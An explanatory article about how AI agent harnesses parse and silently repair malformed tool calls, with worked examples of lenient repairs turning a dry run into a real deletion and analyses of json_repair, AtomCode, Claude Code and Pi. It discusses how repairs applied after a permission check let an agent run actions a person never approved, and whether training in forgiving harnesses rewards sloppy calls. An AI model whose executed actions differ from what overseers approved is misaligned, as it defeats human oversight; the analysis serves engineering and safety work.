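# When lenient parsing of model output silently changes what an agent does

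## What happens between a model's output and an agent's action?

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that can take actions such as searching a database, editing a file or sending an email. The model only produces text. To take an action, it writes a *tool call*, a short request in an agreed format that names a tool and gives its arguments. The *harness*, the program that runs the agent, parses the model's output, runs the tools and returns the results.

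Models do not always format tool calls correctly. They may drop a bracket, misspell a field name, or get cut off partway. A strict harness rejects a malformed call and returns an error. A lenient one repairs the text, converts values, fills in missing fields, and runs the result. This can save a retry and do no harm, but the call that runs can also differ from the one the model wrote, with no error reported.

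### A tool call is only text

Anthropic's developer documentation page *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The developer declares which tools exist, the model emits a request, and the developer's code carries out the request and sends back the result.

The model learns about the tools through text as well. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, the tool definitions go into the system message, the block of instructions that accompanies the conversation, in a syntax the model saw in training. According to Armin Ronacher's blog post *Better Models* (July 2026), the server combines the conversation, the instructions and the tool list into one long prompt with special marker tokens. At some point the model, having trained on that format, writes something that the server or the client interprets as a call. Ronacher calls this "rather crude in-band signalling",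 meaning that the call travels in the same stream as the prose and only conventions about markers distinguish the two.

Models write tool calls in different formats. Many use JSON, a data format explained below, while others write something close to a line of Python code. According to *Tool Calling*, a manual page for the open-source model server vLLM, the Llama 3.2 models emit no marker at the start or end of a call, so software has to work out from the text alone where the call begins.

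### JSON, schemas and an invented tool

JSON (JavaScript Object Notation) is a way of writing structured data as plain text. *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017), the internet standard for JSON, allows strings of text, numbers, `true`, `false` and `null`, plus two structures that hold other values: arrays, which are ordered lists, and objects, which pair names with values inside curly brackets. The grammar is small and strict. Names need double quotes, `true` must be lowercase, and a comma may separate two pairs but not follow the last one.

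The JSON standard requires software that produces JSON to conform strictly to its grammar. A parser must accept all valid JSON, but it also "MAY accept non-JSON forms or extensions". So a lenient parser does not violate the standard, but the standard doesn't define what the extra forms mean.

JSON determines only the form of the text. A *schema* is a formal description of the fields, types and allowed values that a tool accepts. *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), a working draft for the schema language of the same name, treats a schema as a set of rules that separates JSON documents that fit from those that don't. A validator is a program that applies these rules.

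Take an invented tool, purely as an illustration. `delete_records` removes old rows from a database table, and its schema looks like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "table":           {"type": "string"},
    "older_than_days": {"type": "integer"},
    "dry_run":         {"type": "boolean", "default": false},
    "limit":           {"type": "integer"}
  },
  "required": ["table", "older_than_days"],
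  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

`table` names the table, and `older_than_days` sets the age beyond which the tool deletes rows. If `dry_run` is true, the tool counts the matching rows without deleting them. `dry_run` defaults to false, so the tool deletes the rows if a call omits the field. `limit` optionally caps the number of rows.

Without its last two lines, the schema would accept objects with missing or extra fields. According to the JSON Schema project's guide, a field can be left out unless the schema lists it as required. Extra fields are also valid by default, according to a test case in the Go programming language's code repository, and a schema author who wants to forbid them has to write `"additionalProperties": false`.

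Now suppose a user asks how many session records older than 90 days the agent could clear out, looking at 500 at most. A correct call would be:

```json
{
  "name": "delete_records",
  "arguments": {
    "table": "sessions",
    "older_than_days": 90,
    "dry_run": true,
    "limit": 500
  }
}
```

### One call, stage by stage

The model generates this text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Some providers can use constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the schema. *Better Models* describes a model without this constraint as "merely following a learned convention". Generation can also stop too soon. Anthropic returns a reason for each stop, such as the output reaching its length limit.

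Software then has to extract the call from the output. With a commercial provider, this happens on the provider's servers, where the developer can't see it. With an open model, whoever runs the server picks the parser. vLLM lists more than twenty parsers, mostly one per model family, and the one for the xLAM models alone looks for calls in several places, including bare JSON lists, code blocks and special tags. vLLM's manual warns that when nothing constrains generation, the extracted arguments "may occasionally be malformed". NVIDIA's *Tool Calling* explains that users of its Dynamo serving system can choose between Dynamo's own parser and the one in the underlying engine. A configuration setting can therefore change which code parses the same model output.

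Providers deliver a tool call's arguments to the developer's program in different forms. OpenAI sends a string containing JSON, which the client has to parse. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes an object with named values, ready to use. Parsing still happens in the second case, but it finishes before the developer's code receives the arguments.

Next, the harness can validate the arguments against the schema, but this step is optional and easy to leave out. The quickstart example in vLLM's manual parses the arguments and passes them straight to a Python function. Python raises an error if an argument is missing or has an unknown name, but it does not check types, so the string `"90"` would be accepted in place of the number 90.

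Many harnesses also have a permission check, which asks a person or applies a policy before a risky tool runs. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (Iyer, 2026) argues that validation has to come before this check. The check relies on stored information about each tool, such as a risk label, and a tool that does not exist has none. A harness that runs whatever the check does not reject will then attempt the invented call, though Iyer grants that a harness that refuses all unknown names avoids the problem. Similarly, if a person approves `delete_records` with `dry_run` set to true and a later step changes the arguments, the agent runs a call that the person did not approve.

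The tool then executes with the arguments it received and defaults for the rest. If it runs a shell command, more parsing follows. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) count five handovers on the way to the program in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, and each can alter the command.

Finally, the harness sends the result back to the model, here perhaps "412 matching rows, nothing deleted", with an identifier that ties it to the call. If the call failed, the harness can return an error message instead. Anthropic gives the example of a missing `location` parameter, and reports that its model Claude retries an invalid call two or three times with corrections before giving up. These retries depend on the harness returning an error. The model receives the schema, its own text and the returned result, but not the arguments the tool actually ran with.

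### Six ways to get a call wrong

The table gives one faulty version of the `delete_records` call for each kind of error.

| Error | What the model writes | Can a schema check detect it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad syntax | `"dry_run": True` | The check never starts: a strict parser has already failed |
| Cut-off text | `{"table": "sessions", "older_than_days": 90, "dry_r` | As for bad syntax |
| Wrong type | `"older_than_days": "90"` | Yes |
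| Missing field | no `older_than_days` | Yes, if the schema lists the field as required |
| Unknown field | `"dryrun": true` | Yes, if the schema forbids extra fields |
| Valid but mistaken value | `"older_than_days": 9` | No |

When a model's output has bad syntax or is cut off, the order of parsing and repair matters a great deal. A strict parser always catches a call that stops early, because a JSON object without its final bracket is not JSON. If a repair layer (software that turns malformed output into something that parses) closes the brackets first, the schema check examines the repaired call, and passing it is no evidence about the text the model wrote.

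Strong models now rarely make plain format errors, but they still sometimes omit required fields. *AgentEscapeBench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-step tool use, counted each model's failed calls per task. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 averaged 0.0 calls in the wrong format at all four difficulty levels. At the hardest level, they left out a required field 0.3, 0.5 and 1.1 times per task, respectively. The older GPT-5 did so 8.7 times per task at an easier level. The counts come from the test server's error feedback, so they miss any fault that a parser had already fixed.

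Models also still produce values of the wrong type. vLLM lists it as a known issue that Llama models can write an array as a string. Iyer gave ten models prompts designed to provoke bad calls and had them answer in plain JSON, and even Claude Opus 4.8 produced eight type violations. In the same experiment, the models called nonexistent tools 34 times in plain JSON, compared with 3 times through an interface that enforced the schema. The table leaves out this error because it concerns the tool's name, not its arguments.

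*Better Models* describes the best-documented case of unknown fields. Pi, a harness for coding agents, has an editing tool that takes pairs of old and new text. In long sessions, Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes added invented fields to a pair, such as `requireUnique`, `matchCase` or `oldText2`. Pi rejected these calls and asked the model to try again. When Ronacher continued one user's session, about a fifth of the attempts failed this way. In the failed calls Ronacher inspected, the old and new text were correct to the byte, so dropping the extra fields would apparently have given the right edit.

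By design, schema validation cannot catch a value that is valid but mistaken. Dusseault and colleagues forbid a validator to accept or reject on any factor besides the schema and the input. If the schema requires an integer, 9 passes even when the user wanted 90, because neither the schema nor the input records what the user wanted. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) makes the same distinction when it sorts agent errors, with one category for violations of the tool's specification and another for calls with the right tool and format but the wrong date or person.

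*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers on agent failures, cites the finding that models tend to make up a plausible value when the user's request lacks a required one. A schema would have caught the missing field, but it can't catch the mistaken value that replaces it.

### When the executed call differs from the emitted one

Albayaydh and colleagues also reproduce a list of seven tool-use errors from an earlier benchmark, ToolScan: too few calls, repeated calls, invented function names, bad formatting, and wrong argument names, types or values. All seven are the model's mistakes. The list doesn't include cases where software later alters a correct call or turns a faulty one into a different action.

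The *emitted call* is the call as the model wrote it. The *executed call* is the call the tool ran, after any repairs, conversions and defaults were applied. A *silent change* is a difference in meaning between the two that raises no error.

Suppose the model calls the tool to count the old sessions but omits an underscore and writes `"dryrun": true`. The harness does not recognize the field and drops it. (*Better Models* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, silently filters out unexpected fields.) The schema allows `dry_run` to be absent, so the tool uses the default, false. As a result, the executed call deletes 412 rows, even though the call the model emitted requested a dry run. Software routinely drops unknown fields and fills in defaults, and neither step produced an error here.

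Yang and colleagues classify a change as silent when the result returned to the agent contains neither an error flag nor a parsing error message, and as loud otherwise. A change that produces the result "412 rows deleted" is therefore silent. A careful model or reader might notice it from that result, but only after the rows have been deleted.

The words "in meaning" exclude differences that leave the data the same, such as extra spaces or a different order of fields. Dusseault and colleagues define two JSON values as equal in such cases. A call's meaning depends on what the tool's description says. If the model leaves out `dry_run` and the description gives false as the default, the call means a real deletion, even if the user doesn't want one.

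Yang and colleagues measure changes against the call the model emitted, even though the user's wish is what counts in the end, so that they can tell a change on the way to the tool from an error in generation. If the user wants 90 days, the model writes 9 and the tool runs with 9, the error is the model's. If the model writes 90 and the tool runs with 9, the fault is in the software, and a better model would not help. Comparing the outcome with the user's wish would not separate these cases, because the tool deletes the wrong rows in both. The emitted call is also easier to establish than a wish, provided that the harness logs the raw text before anything changes it. It is slightly awkward that, by this measure, a conversion that happens to turn the model's 9 into the 90 the user wanted is also a silent change.

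Comparing the call a model emitted with the call that ran is harder when the text is malformed, because a broken call may have no settled meaning. If the only fault is a stray comma, the call has one sensible reading, and removing the comma doesn't change it. `"dryrun": true` is invalid under the schema, but a reader wouldn't take it for an order to delete. With `"limit": 5,00`, it is hard to say whether the model meant 500 or 5, so the software determines which number the tool receives.

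## Why do agent builders repair bad calls, and does that make models worse at writing them?

The usual argument for repairing malformed calls is that the intended action is often clear, so refusing it seems pedantic. Many of these calls are far less ambiguous than `"limit": 5,00`. For example, when Claude Opus 4.8 added a stray `requireUnique` to a correct edit in Pi, anyone reading the call could still identify the intended edit.

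A refusal also takes time and tokens, because the model has to write the whole call again. In *Deterministic `editToolCall` JSON parse failure on `cursor-agent`*, a post on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, one user describes sessions with 30 to 60 file edits of 20 to 90 KB each. In the bad sessions every edit failed, apparently because a comma was missing after the file path. Pi estimates 3.5 characters per token, according to Releasebot's *Earendil Works Release Notes* (2026), a copy of the notes that Pi's maker publishes with each version. At that rate, the model has to write about 26,000 tokens again to add the missing comma to a 90 KB edit.

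Trying again may not help either. The same user reports that Cursor's agent rewound the session to its last valid state and had the model write the edit again. The same error came back at the same byte, and the program stopped after several attempts. A rewind like this presumably gives the model no new information, whereas Pi shows the model the validation error. But a harness that inserted the comma would have avoided the loop.

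Some repairs exist because the tool changed. According to Pi's *Changelog* (2026), Pi changed its editing tool in March 2026 to accept only a list of edits, in order to reduce invalid calls. Saved sessions still contained calls in the old format, with a single edit, and a model that continues such a session is likely to copy that format. Pi therefore added a hook, a function that rewrites a call's arguments before validation, to convert the old format to the new one. oh-my-pi, a derivative of Pi, also wraps a plain string in a one-item list when the schema requires a list.

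### The robustness principle and its critics

Internet engineers argued about lenient parsing long before AI agents existed. The early network connected machines from many makers, whose programs didn't always implement a specification the same way. Postel (1980), in *DoD Standard Transmission Control Protocol*, told people implementing TCP, one of the internet's basic protocols, to "be conservative in what you do, be liberal in what you accept from others". Engineers came to call this the robustness principle. Braden (1989), in *Requirements for Internet Hosts*, applies it to error codes. If a specification defines four codes and a fifth arrives, the program may log it but must not break.

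The JSON standard likewise allows parsers to accept text that isn't JSON. Braden's example is an easy case, though, because a fifth error code probably comes from a newer version of the protocol, and a program can ignore it without guessing what anyone meant. A program that treats `old_str` as `old_string` is guessing, even if the guess is nearly always a good one.

Eric Allman wrote the mail server sendmail, which had to handle a lot of badly formed mail. In *The Robustness Principle Reconsidered* (2011), he argues that the robustness principle suited a network of people who cooperated. On a network with hostile senders, accepting input liberally is a security problem. It also lets careless implementations survive, because the badly formed mail they send still gets delivered. Allman favors a middle ground over rejecting everything that is slightly off.

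Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus (2012) are stricter in *A Patch for Postel's Robustness Principle*. They belong to a school called language-theoretic security, which treats the set of inputs a program accepts as a formal language. They think a programmer should define that language exactly and check the whole input against it before acting on any part. They are mainly concerned about attackers, who can exploit differences in how two programs interpret the same malformed input.

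The criticism of tolerance most relevant to agents concerns its effect on the sender. *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (RFC 9413; Thomson and Schinazi, 2023) describes how a tolerated error becomes permanent. A program sends something slightly wrong and the receivers accept it, so the program's author sees no failure and doesn't fix it. Other programs come to depend on the wrong form, and eventually any new receiver has to accept it too, or fail to communicate with everyone else. The RFC recommends "virtuous intolerance", which means failing visibly so that the fault reaches someone who can correct it.

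With an AI agent, the sender is a model, and no one can fix it by editing a line of code. An error message can help the model correct its calls for the rest of that session, while training can change how it writes calls in general. A harness that silently repairs bad calls removes the error message. If a company also trains its models inside such a harness, the training may not correct the habit either. The Pi case may be an example of this.

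### Newer Claude models and Pi's editing tool

*Better Models* describes invented fields in a list called `edits`, where each item should have only two fields, `oldText` and `newText`. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 both added such fields, but older Claude models did not. This surprised Ronacher because malformed calls are usually a weakness of small models, and here the better models did worse than their predecessors.

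The invented field names varied a lot. Besides `requireUnique`, `matchCase` and `oldText2`, Ronacher saw `type`, `id`, `kind`, `in_file`, `forceMatchCount`, `children`, `notes`, `cost` and, once, `event.0.additionalProperties`. They appeared at the end of the item, after the replacement text.

The failure never occurred on a fresh request to edit a file. It appeared only in some longer sessions, where the model had read files, worked out a problem and then written an edit of several lines. Ronacher needed session transcripts from another user, Petr Baudis, to reproduce it, and the failure rate of about 20% comes from continuing Baudis's session. If retries failed at the same rate, each successful edit would take 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 attempts on average.

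Ronacher then removed thinking blocks, the passages of reasoning that a Claude model writes before acting, from the transcript that the harness sends back to the model. This halved the failure rate. Turning on strict mode, which constrains the call to its schema while the model generates it, ended the failures in these runs. *Better Models* gives no number of trials, and the 20% comes from one session that was already known to be bad, so it should not be read as the error rate of Opus 4.8 in Pi or in other harnesses.

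Ronacher also tried OpenAI's Codex models, which did not show the problem. Ronacher did not test GPT-5.6, for lack of access, or Claude Fable, in case Anthropic's safety classifiers silently passed the requests to Opus.

### What Claude Code accepts

Anthropic's Claude Code is not open source, but its users have a compressed copy of the code on their machines, and Ronacher read that. The client turned out to tolerate many kinds of mistake:

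- It searches the model's visible text for pieces of tool-call markup that should not be there. When it finds some, it reports this to Anthropic and has the model try again.
- It repairs broken Unicode escapes, the codes that stand for characters in JSON text, including cases where only half of a two-part code is present.
- It accepts other names for a tool's fields. The editing tool's schema asks for `old_string`, `new_string` and `file_path`, but `old_str`, `new_str` and `path` work too. Ronacher suspects that `old_str` dates from a text-editing tool that Anthropic documents publicly and used in earlier training.
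- It converts values to the expected type.
- It drops fields that it does not recognize.

The client repairs bad calls "mostly silently", in Ronacher's words, so apart from the retries, the model gets no sign of most repairs. The client also does not use strict mode. Ronacher guesses that some requests would fail if it did, because Anthropic limits the complexity of strict tool definitions.

Accepting `path` for `file_path` rarely changes what a call means. Dropping unknown fields is riskier, because a filter that checks only whether a name is in the schema cannot distinguish meaningless fields from ones that affect the edit. Among the invented names in Pi, `notes` and `cost` look like noise, but `requireUnique: true` seems to mean that the edit should be made only if the old text occurs once. Dropping that field changes nothing if the tool already refuses ambiguous matches, but it removes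 a safeguard if the tool replaces the first match it finds. The `oldText2` and `newText2` fields that Ronacher shows were empty strings, but if they had held text, dropping them would have discarded an edit.

Pi is sometimes lenient too. It rejected the invented fields, but until a fix in October 2026 it silently ran some calls with broken JSON, using only the fields it had parsed before the error, according to Releasebot. Since November it has also converted numeric strings to numbers and wrapped single values in lists for a wider range of tools.

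### Does a forgiving harness train sloppy models?

*Better Models* suggests reinforcement learning as a possible cause. Anthropic probably trains its recent models this way inside Claude Code or something like it. This training makes rewarded behavior more likely. If the harness drops a stray field and the edit succeeds, the model earns the same reward as for a clean call, so training doesn't discourage it from adding fields.

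Suppose a model adds a stray field to a call with probability *p*, and its expected reward is *c* without the field and *s* with it. Its overall expected reward is (1 − *p*)*c* + *ps*, which changes with *p* at the rate *s* − *c*. If the harness fully repairs the mistake, *s* equals *c*, and training neither encourages nor discourages the habit. This explains why the habit persists once it exists, but not how it starts.

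Ronacher suggests that the extra fields may come from practice with Claude Code's own editing tool, which is flat and takes a path, an old string, a new string and an optional flag, `replace_all`. After using it many thousands of times, a model may have learned that an edit can end with one more optional field. Pi's tool has the same place for a field but no familiar name for it, so the model makes up a different one each time. This would explain why there were dozens of names and no single recurring alias. It would also explain why the fields appear where they do, because after closing a string several hundred tokens long, the model has to choose between a closing bracket and a comma, and a comma commits it to writing another field.

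This second idea does not require a forgiving harness. A model that practised on one tool in a fully strict harness could form the same expectation and carry it over to Pi. *Better Models* presents the two ideas together, but leniency is the cause only in the first.

A strict harness might not correct the model much either. If it rejects the call, shows the error and lets the model retry, and the reward depends only on finishing the task, then *s* is almost as high as *c*. The model learns from rejection only if retries reduce the reward, for example through a token limit or a length penalty. Grading by outcome is generally sensible, and Anthropic advises developers who evaluate tools to avoid verifiers that reject correct answers over formatting or punctuation. This advice is about evaluation and isn't evidence of how Anthropic trains its models, but training that followed the same rule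 would not penalize stray fields in any harness that let the task finish.

Reverse causation could also explain what Ronacher saw. Anthropic's engineers may have seen malformed calls in their reports and added repairs in response. The client would have the same list of repairs in either case. Both explanations could also be true if the repairs began as a response and later removed the pressure to improve the calls.

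A bug in Pi may also have contributed. According to Releasebot, Pi fixed a bug on November 20, 2026 that had left the rule forbidding extra arguments out of the schema when Pi sent tools to Anthropic without strict mode. If the bug already existed in July and affected the items inside `edits`, Opus 4.8 was never given the rule it broke. It would still have invented the fields, but the mistake would be more forgivable. The bug alone doesn't explain why older Claude models behaved well, unless they were more cautious about fields the schema didn't mention.

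None of these accounts easily explains why failures halved when the harness removed old thinking blocks from the transcript, since the model's training is the same either way. Perhaps the old reasoning makes a session look more like the ones the model trained on, which would strengthen habits from Claude Code. Or it may contain remarks, such as a note that the text must be unique, that the model then turns into a field. The model could also be copying earlier failed calls in the transcript. Ronacher's tests do not distinguish between these explanations.

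OpenAI's Codex models had no such trouble, but this doesn't clearly support the training hypothesis, because OpenAI's harness isn't purely strict. *06 file edit patch*, an anonymous guide to how coding harnesses work, describes a lenient mode in the Codex patch parser that fixes extra whitespace and missing markers. If that is right, leniency in a company's own harness isn't enough to produce invented fields elsewhere. But the source is weak, and a patch is a block of text with few named fields, so the corresponding bad habit would look different.

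A research group could settle the question with a controlled experiment that trains four copies of one open-weight model on the same coding tasks. The training would vary in two ways: whether the harness drops unknown fields or rejects them with a small reward penalty, and whether the editing tool always has the same shape or many different ones. The group would then test each copy on a nested tool like Pi's, without strict mode. If the copies trained with the harness that drops unknown fields invented more fields, whichever tools they had practised on, that would support the claim about leniency. If the copies that had practised on a single shape did worse in both harnesses, the problem would be too much practice with one tool.

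Two smaller tests need no training. One replays the July transcripts with a schema that clearly forbids extra fields. The other adds an optional `replace_all` to each item in Pi's `edits`. If the model then used `replace_all` and the random field names disappeared, Ronacher's account of the missing optional field would look much stronger.

For now, the claim that lenient harnesses make models worse at writing calls is a reasonable conjecture. The mechanism is coherent and the timing fits, but no one outside Anthropic can see the training, and the observations also fit at least one explanation that doesn't involve leniency. If the claim is true, a company could address the problem without involving users by keeping the repairs in its product and subtracting a little reward for each one during training.

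In his note on *Better Models*, Simon Willison points out that OpenAI has described training its models to use a particular patch tool, and asks whether harnesses like Pi should now include several editing tools and choose one to suit the model. That would reduce errors without repairing any calls. It would also resemble the entrenchment that Thomson and Schinazi describe, since every harness would have to copy the behavior of a dominant one. Ronacher expects something like this, and adds that much of what would need copying is undocumented.

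### What has happened since July

Anthropic does not appear to have responded publicly to *Better Models*. Its closest statement is the September 1 entry in its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), which tells developers to use strict tool use or structured outputs if they need a guarantee that tool inputs match the schema. This implies that Claude may depart from a schema without them, but the entry does not cover why this happens or whether newer models do it more often.

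Anthropic has since released several models, including Claude Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. There seems to be no published rerun of Ronacher's test on any of them, so it is unknown whether they still invent fields. Ordinary use of Pi would not show whether they do, because Pi has changed too. According to Releasebot, Pi now prefers strict mode for Claude's tools, which hides the tendency without removing it. In November, Pi also replaced Opus 4.8 with Opus 5.5 as its default Claude model.

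The tendency could still appear in large setups. Anthropic rejects a strict request if the tools are too many or too complex. According to Releasebot, Pi then resends the request without strict mode, and since November 9 it has kept strict mode off for those tools for the rest of the session to avoid repeated rejections. An agent connected to many outside services is the most likely to reach these limits, so it may go through a long session with nothing enforcing the schema during generation. Those sessions would be a good place to look for invented fields in the newer models.

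### When the fault is not in the model

Some malformed calls come from the servers, parsers and schema translations between the model's weights and the harness, rather than from the model's habits. The same model can therefore behave differently depending on who runs it.

The clearest evidence comes from comparing hosts of the same model. In 2025, Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the open-weight Kimi models, began publishing such a comparison, called *K2 Vendor Verifier*. It sends the same requests to different companies that host the same Kimi model and counts, among other things, the tool calls that fail their schema. Results differed between hosts even though they all claimed to serve the same weights, which suggests that the differences came from how they ran the model.

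The Cursor user's complaint has the same form, though it is one person's account. In a forum post, the user compared six sessions with Claude Opus 4.7, all with the same prompt template and program version. The prefix of each tool call's identifier shows whether the call came through Amazon's hosting service, Bedrock, or Google's, Vertex. Every edit through Bedrock failed to parse, and every edit through Vertex succeeded. The user could not choose the route, could not reproduce the failure on a fresh account, and had not kept the request identifiers that would have let Cursor trace the calls. Something else about the affected account might therefore be responsible. The user thinks the model omitted the comma, but such a regular error could also come from a bug in the software that assembles the arguments on their way to Cursor.

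People who run models themselves have similar complaints. In *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent*, Zechner (2025) lists poor support for self-hosted models among the reasons for writing Pi. Other harnesses accept these models, but tool calling in particular tended to go wrong. Zechner blames a shared software library but doesn't identify the fault.

A harness can also cause bad calls through what it sends the model. Releasebot lists a bug, fixed on November 9, in which Pi removed shared definitions from the schemas it sent to Anthropic. Other parts of the schemas still referred to those definitions, so Claude produced wrong arguments, such as a string of JSON where the tool needed an object. Someone who saw only the failed calls would probably blame Claude and might add a conversion from strings to objects, which would stop the errors but leave the schema broken.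 Keeping the exact request alongside the raw output makes this kind of mistake much easier to find.

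## How does repair software guess what a broken call meant?

The JSON grammar can show that a text is invalid, but not what the valid version should have been. Most repair layers therefore rely on rules of thumb about the mistakes models usually make, such as dropping a bracket or putting a sentence of explanation before the call. These rules often recover the right call, but they can also produce a different call that is equally valid JSON.

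### json_repair, step by step

json_repair, by Stefano Baccianella, is a popular Python library for this job. Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*, an index page for open-source AI software, lists about 30 million downloads in a single month, though automated installs inflate such counts. Baccianella's premise is that models' mistakes are "simple enough to be fixed without destroying the content".

The library first tries Python's ordinary JSON parser and returns the result if that succeeds. If it fails, a second parser fixes faults as it reads the text. It adds missing quotes, commas and brackets, and removes comments, prose around the JSON, and code fences (the lines of backticks that mark a code block in Markdown). When a field has a name but no value, the parser supplies an empty string or `null`. If the text is too badly broken, the library returns an empty string.

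The README has this example, with a stray comma after `"admin"` and no final bracket:

```
{"users":[{"name":"Ada","role":"admin",}],"ok":true
```

The library returns one user, Ada, with the role admin, and `ok` set to true. The text could hardly mean anything else.

Developers can skip the first step to save time if they already know that the text is invalid. The README warns against skipping it for valid JSON, because the repair parser may change the structure or values. Only the first step prevents the parser's rules of thumb from overriding correct text.

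A developer can also give the library a schema to guide the repair. In this beta mode, the library fills in missing values, converts values to the expected type, and drops fields the schema forbids, even when the JSON is already valid. Under the README's rules, one call to the library would therefore turn the earlier dry run with the misspelled `dryrun` field into a deletion.

*Salvage mode* goes further and drops list items it cannot repair. In the README's example, one item has the score `"N/A"` where the schema requires a number, so the program would receive a shorter list. It also fills a missing required field with the schema's default, a fixed value, the first allowed option, or an empty list or object. If a cleanup tool had a required field `action` with the options `delete` and `archive`, in that order, a call that left the field out would run as `delete`.

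Salvage mode can turn a plain list into an object by matching values to fields in the order the schema lists them. `["sessions", 90, true, 500]` would become a sensible call to `delete_records`. But field order normally has no meaning in JSON, and someone tidying the schema might swap `older_than_days` and `limit`. The same list would then produce a call covering at most 90 rows older than 500 days, and both numbers would still pass the type check. According to the README, this conversion applies only to unambiguous shapes, but a list of four values for four fields presumably qualifies.

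The library also has a strict mode, unrelated to model providers' strict mode. It raises an error for duplicate field names, missing colons, empty values left by stray commas, and several JSON values in a row. Developers can't use this mode and a schema in the same call.

### One text, two repairs

Suppose `delete_records` also accepts an optional `reason`, a string that it writes to a log. A model emits this call:

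```
{"table": "sessions", "older_than_days": 90,
 "reason": "ignore the old cap, "limit": 100"}
```

The quotes around `limit` end the string too early, so the text isn't valid JSON. One repair puts a backslash before each of those two quotes, which makes them part of the reason. The call then has no limit, so the tool deletes all 412 matching rows. Another repair adds a quote after `cap` and removes the last quote in the text. This makes `limit` a separate field, so the tool deletes 100 rows.

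Each repair changes two characters, and both results fit the schema. A person would choose the first, because the reason is about ignoring a cap. If the reason began with "quarterly cleanup" instead of "ignore the old cap", the punctuation and the two possible repairs would be the same, but the second repair would look right. The call would seem meant to set a limit of 100, with a quote in the wrong place. A program that uses only the punctuation has to repair both calls the same way, so it will get one of them wrong.

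Better rules for quotes and commas cannot fix this, because the information that separates the two readings is in the English.

### AtomCode's last resort

AtomCode, an open-source coding agent, has a longer chain of repairs, which version 4.23.1 of its code package atomcode-core contains in full. It tries these steps in order and stops at the first that works:

1. Parse the text as ordinary JSON.
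2. Apply general fixes, such as removing code fences and trailing commas, quoting bare field names and adding missing brackets, then parse again.
3. If the tool is `edit_file`, find the markers for the file path, old text and new text, and take whatever lies between them.
4. Search the text for anything that looks like a name, a colon and a value, and build a new call from the pieces.
5. If the search finds nothing, return the original text so that the model can see the parse error.

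In the `limit` example, the first two steps fail and the fourth handles the call. It reads the reason up to the next quote, then doesn't recognize `limit` as a field because a quote follows it. The resulting call has no limit with either wording, so in the "quarterly cleanup" version the tool deletes 412 rows instead of 100.

A worse case arises when the quotes surround both the name and the value:

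```
{"table": "sessions", "older_than_days": 365,
 "reason": "was "older_than_days: 30" before"}
```

Here the fourth step finds a second field inside the reason. Later values overwrite earlier ones, so `older_than_days` ends up as 30, and the tool deletes sessions between 30 and 365 days old that the original call would have kept. The model had correctly set the field to 365, and that part of the text was never broken.

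The same step can cut a file short. If a model calls `write_file` to save `print("hi")` and doesn't escape the quotes, the extracted content ends at the first inner quote, and the call would write only `print(` to disk. A schema check would pass because the path and content are both present and both are strings.

Source code is full of quotes that models fail to escape, so the third step sensibly takes everything between the markers instead of stopping at the next quote. But it also turns on `replace_all`, the option to change every occurrence, if the word `true` appears anywhere after the last mention of `replace_all`. If a model writes `"replace_all": false` before the new code and that code contains `return true`, the tool changes every occurrence.

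### Repairs that lose nothing

A repair is lossless if every sensible reading of the broken text gives the same data. It is lossy if it chooses between readings or discards something that could matter.

| Fault | Could the text mean something else? |
| --- | --- |
| Code fence around the call | No |
| `True` instead of `true` | No |
| Comma before a closing bracket | Hardly ever |
| Prose around the call | Yes, it may present the call as an example or withdraw it |
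| Two JSON objects in a row | Yes, the second may correct the first or add to it |
| A name without a value, as in `"limit": }` | Yes, any number would fit |
| Unescaped quote in a string | Yes, as in the `limit` example |

The strict mode of json_repair draws a similar line, since it refuses empty values and several objects in a row.

Even a repair that is normally lossless can change a call's arguments if the code is crude. The general fixes in atomcode-core remove trailing commas by replacing `,}` with `}` throughout the text, including inside strings. Suppose a string contains the regular expression (a pattern for searching text) `a{2,}`, which matches two or more of the letter a. If the call has a trailing comma elsewhere, the repair also changes this pattern to `a{2}`, which matches exactly two. A parser that tracks whether it is inside a string would avoid this mistake.

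The replacement also misses a trailing comma when a line break separates the comma from the bracket, as in most neatly formatted JSON. The call then goes to the fourth step, which can't parse lists and turns `["a", "b"]` into the text `["a"`. A later type check would catch this error unless something converts the text back into a list first.

A repair that handles each backslash separately can miss evidence from the others. JSON uses backslashes to write special characters, so a model has to double each backslash in a regular expression, and models often don't. AtomCode doubles the backslash in `\d`, which matches a digit, because JSON has no such code. It leaves `\b` alone because that is JSON's code for a backspace. In `"\bid\d+"`, the undoubled `\d` suggests that the model wasn't doubling backslashes and that `\b` was meant as a word boundary. The repaired pattern instead looks for a backspace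 before `id`, so the search would almost certainly find nothing, and the agent might conclude that the code has no names like `id42`.

### Asking another model to fix the call

A harness can also use a language model to turn the broken text into a valid version. The advantage over rules is that a model can use the meaning of the words. It would probably treat "ignore the old cap" as a sign that there is no limit, and "quarterly cleanup" as a sign that the limit is a separate field.

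Because the second model rewrites the whole call, it can change parts that were never broken. It might shorten a long string, correct an unusual table name, or turn a suspicious 9 into 90. If a required field is missing, it may invent a plausible value, a tendency that Albayaydh and colleagues also describe. A second model that is given only the broken text and the schema also has less information than the first about what the user wanted. Sending the error back to the original model avoids this last problem, because that model still has the conversation.

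When an edit fails, the coding assistant Aider asks the model to correct it. According to Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy*, this sometimes fails even after several attempts. The article doesn't measure how often the corrected edit differs in substance from the first, and there seems to be no published figure for any kind of model-written repair.

A harness can at least check whether each number and string in the rewritten call also appears in the broken text. That would catch a 9 that became 90. It wouldn't settle the `limit` example, because 100 appears in the text under both readings.

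### Approximate matching in file edits

Coding agents face a similar problem when a call is valid JSON but doesn't match the file. Many editing tools, including those of Pi and Claude Code, take the old text and its replacement, then find the old text in the file and replace it. If the old text isn't there, the tool can reject the edit or look for a close match.

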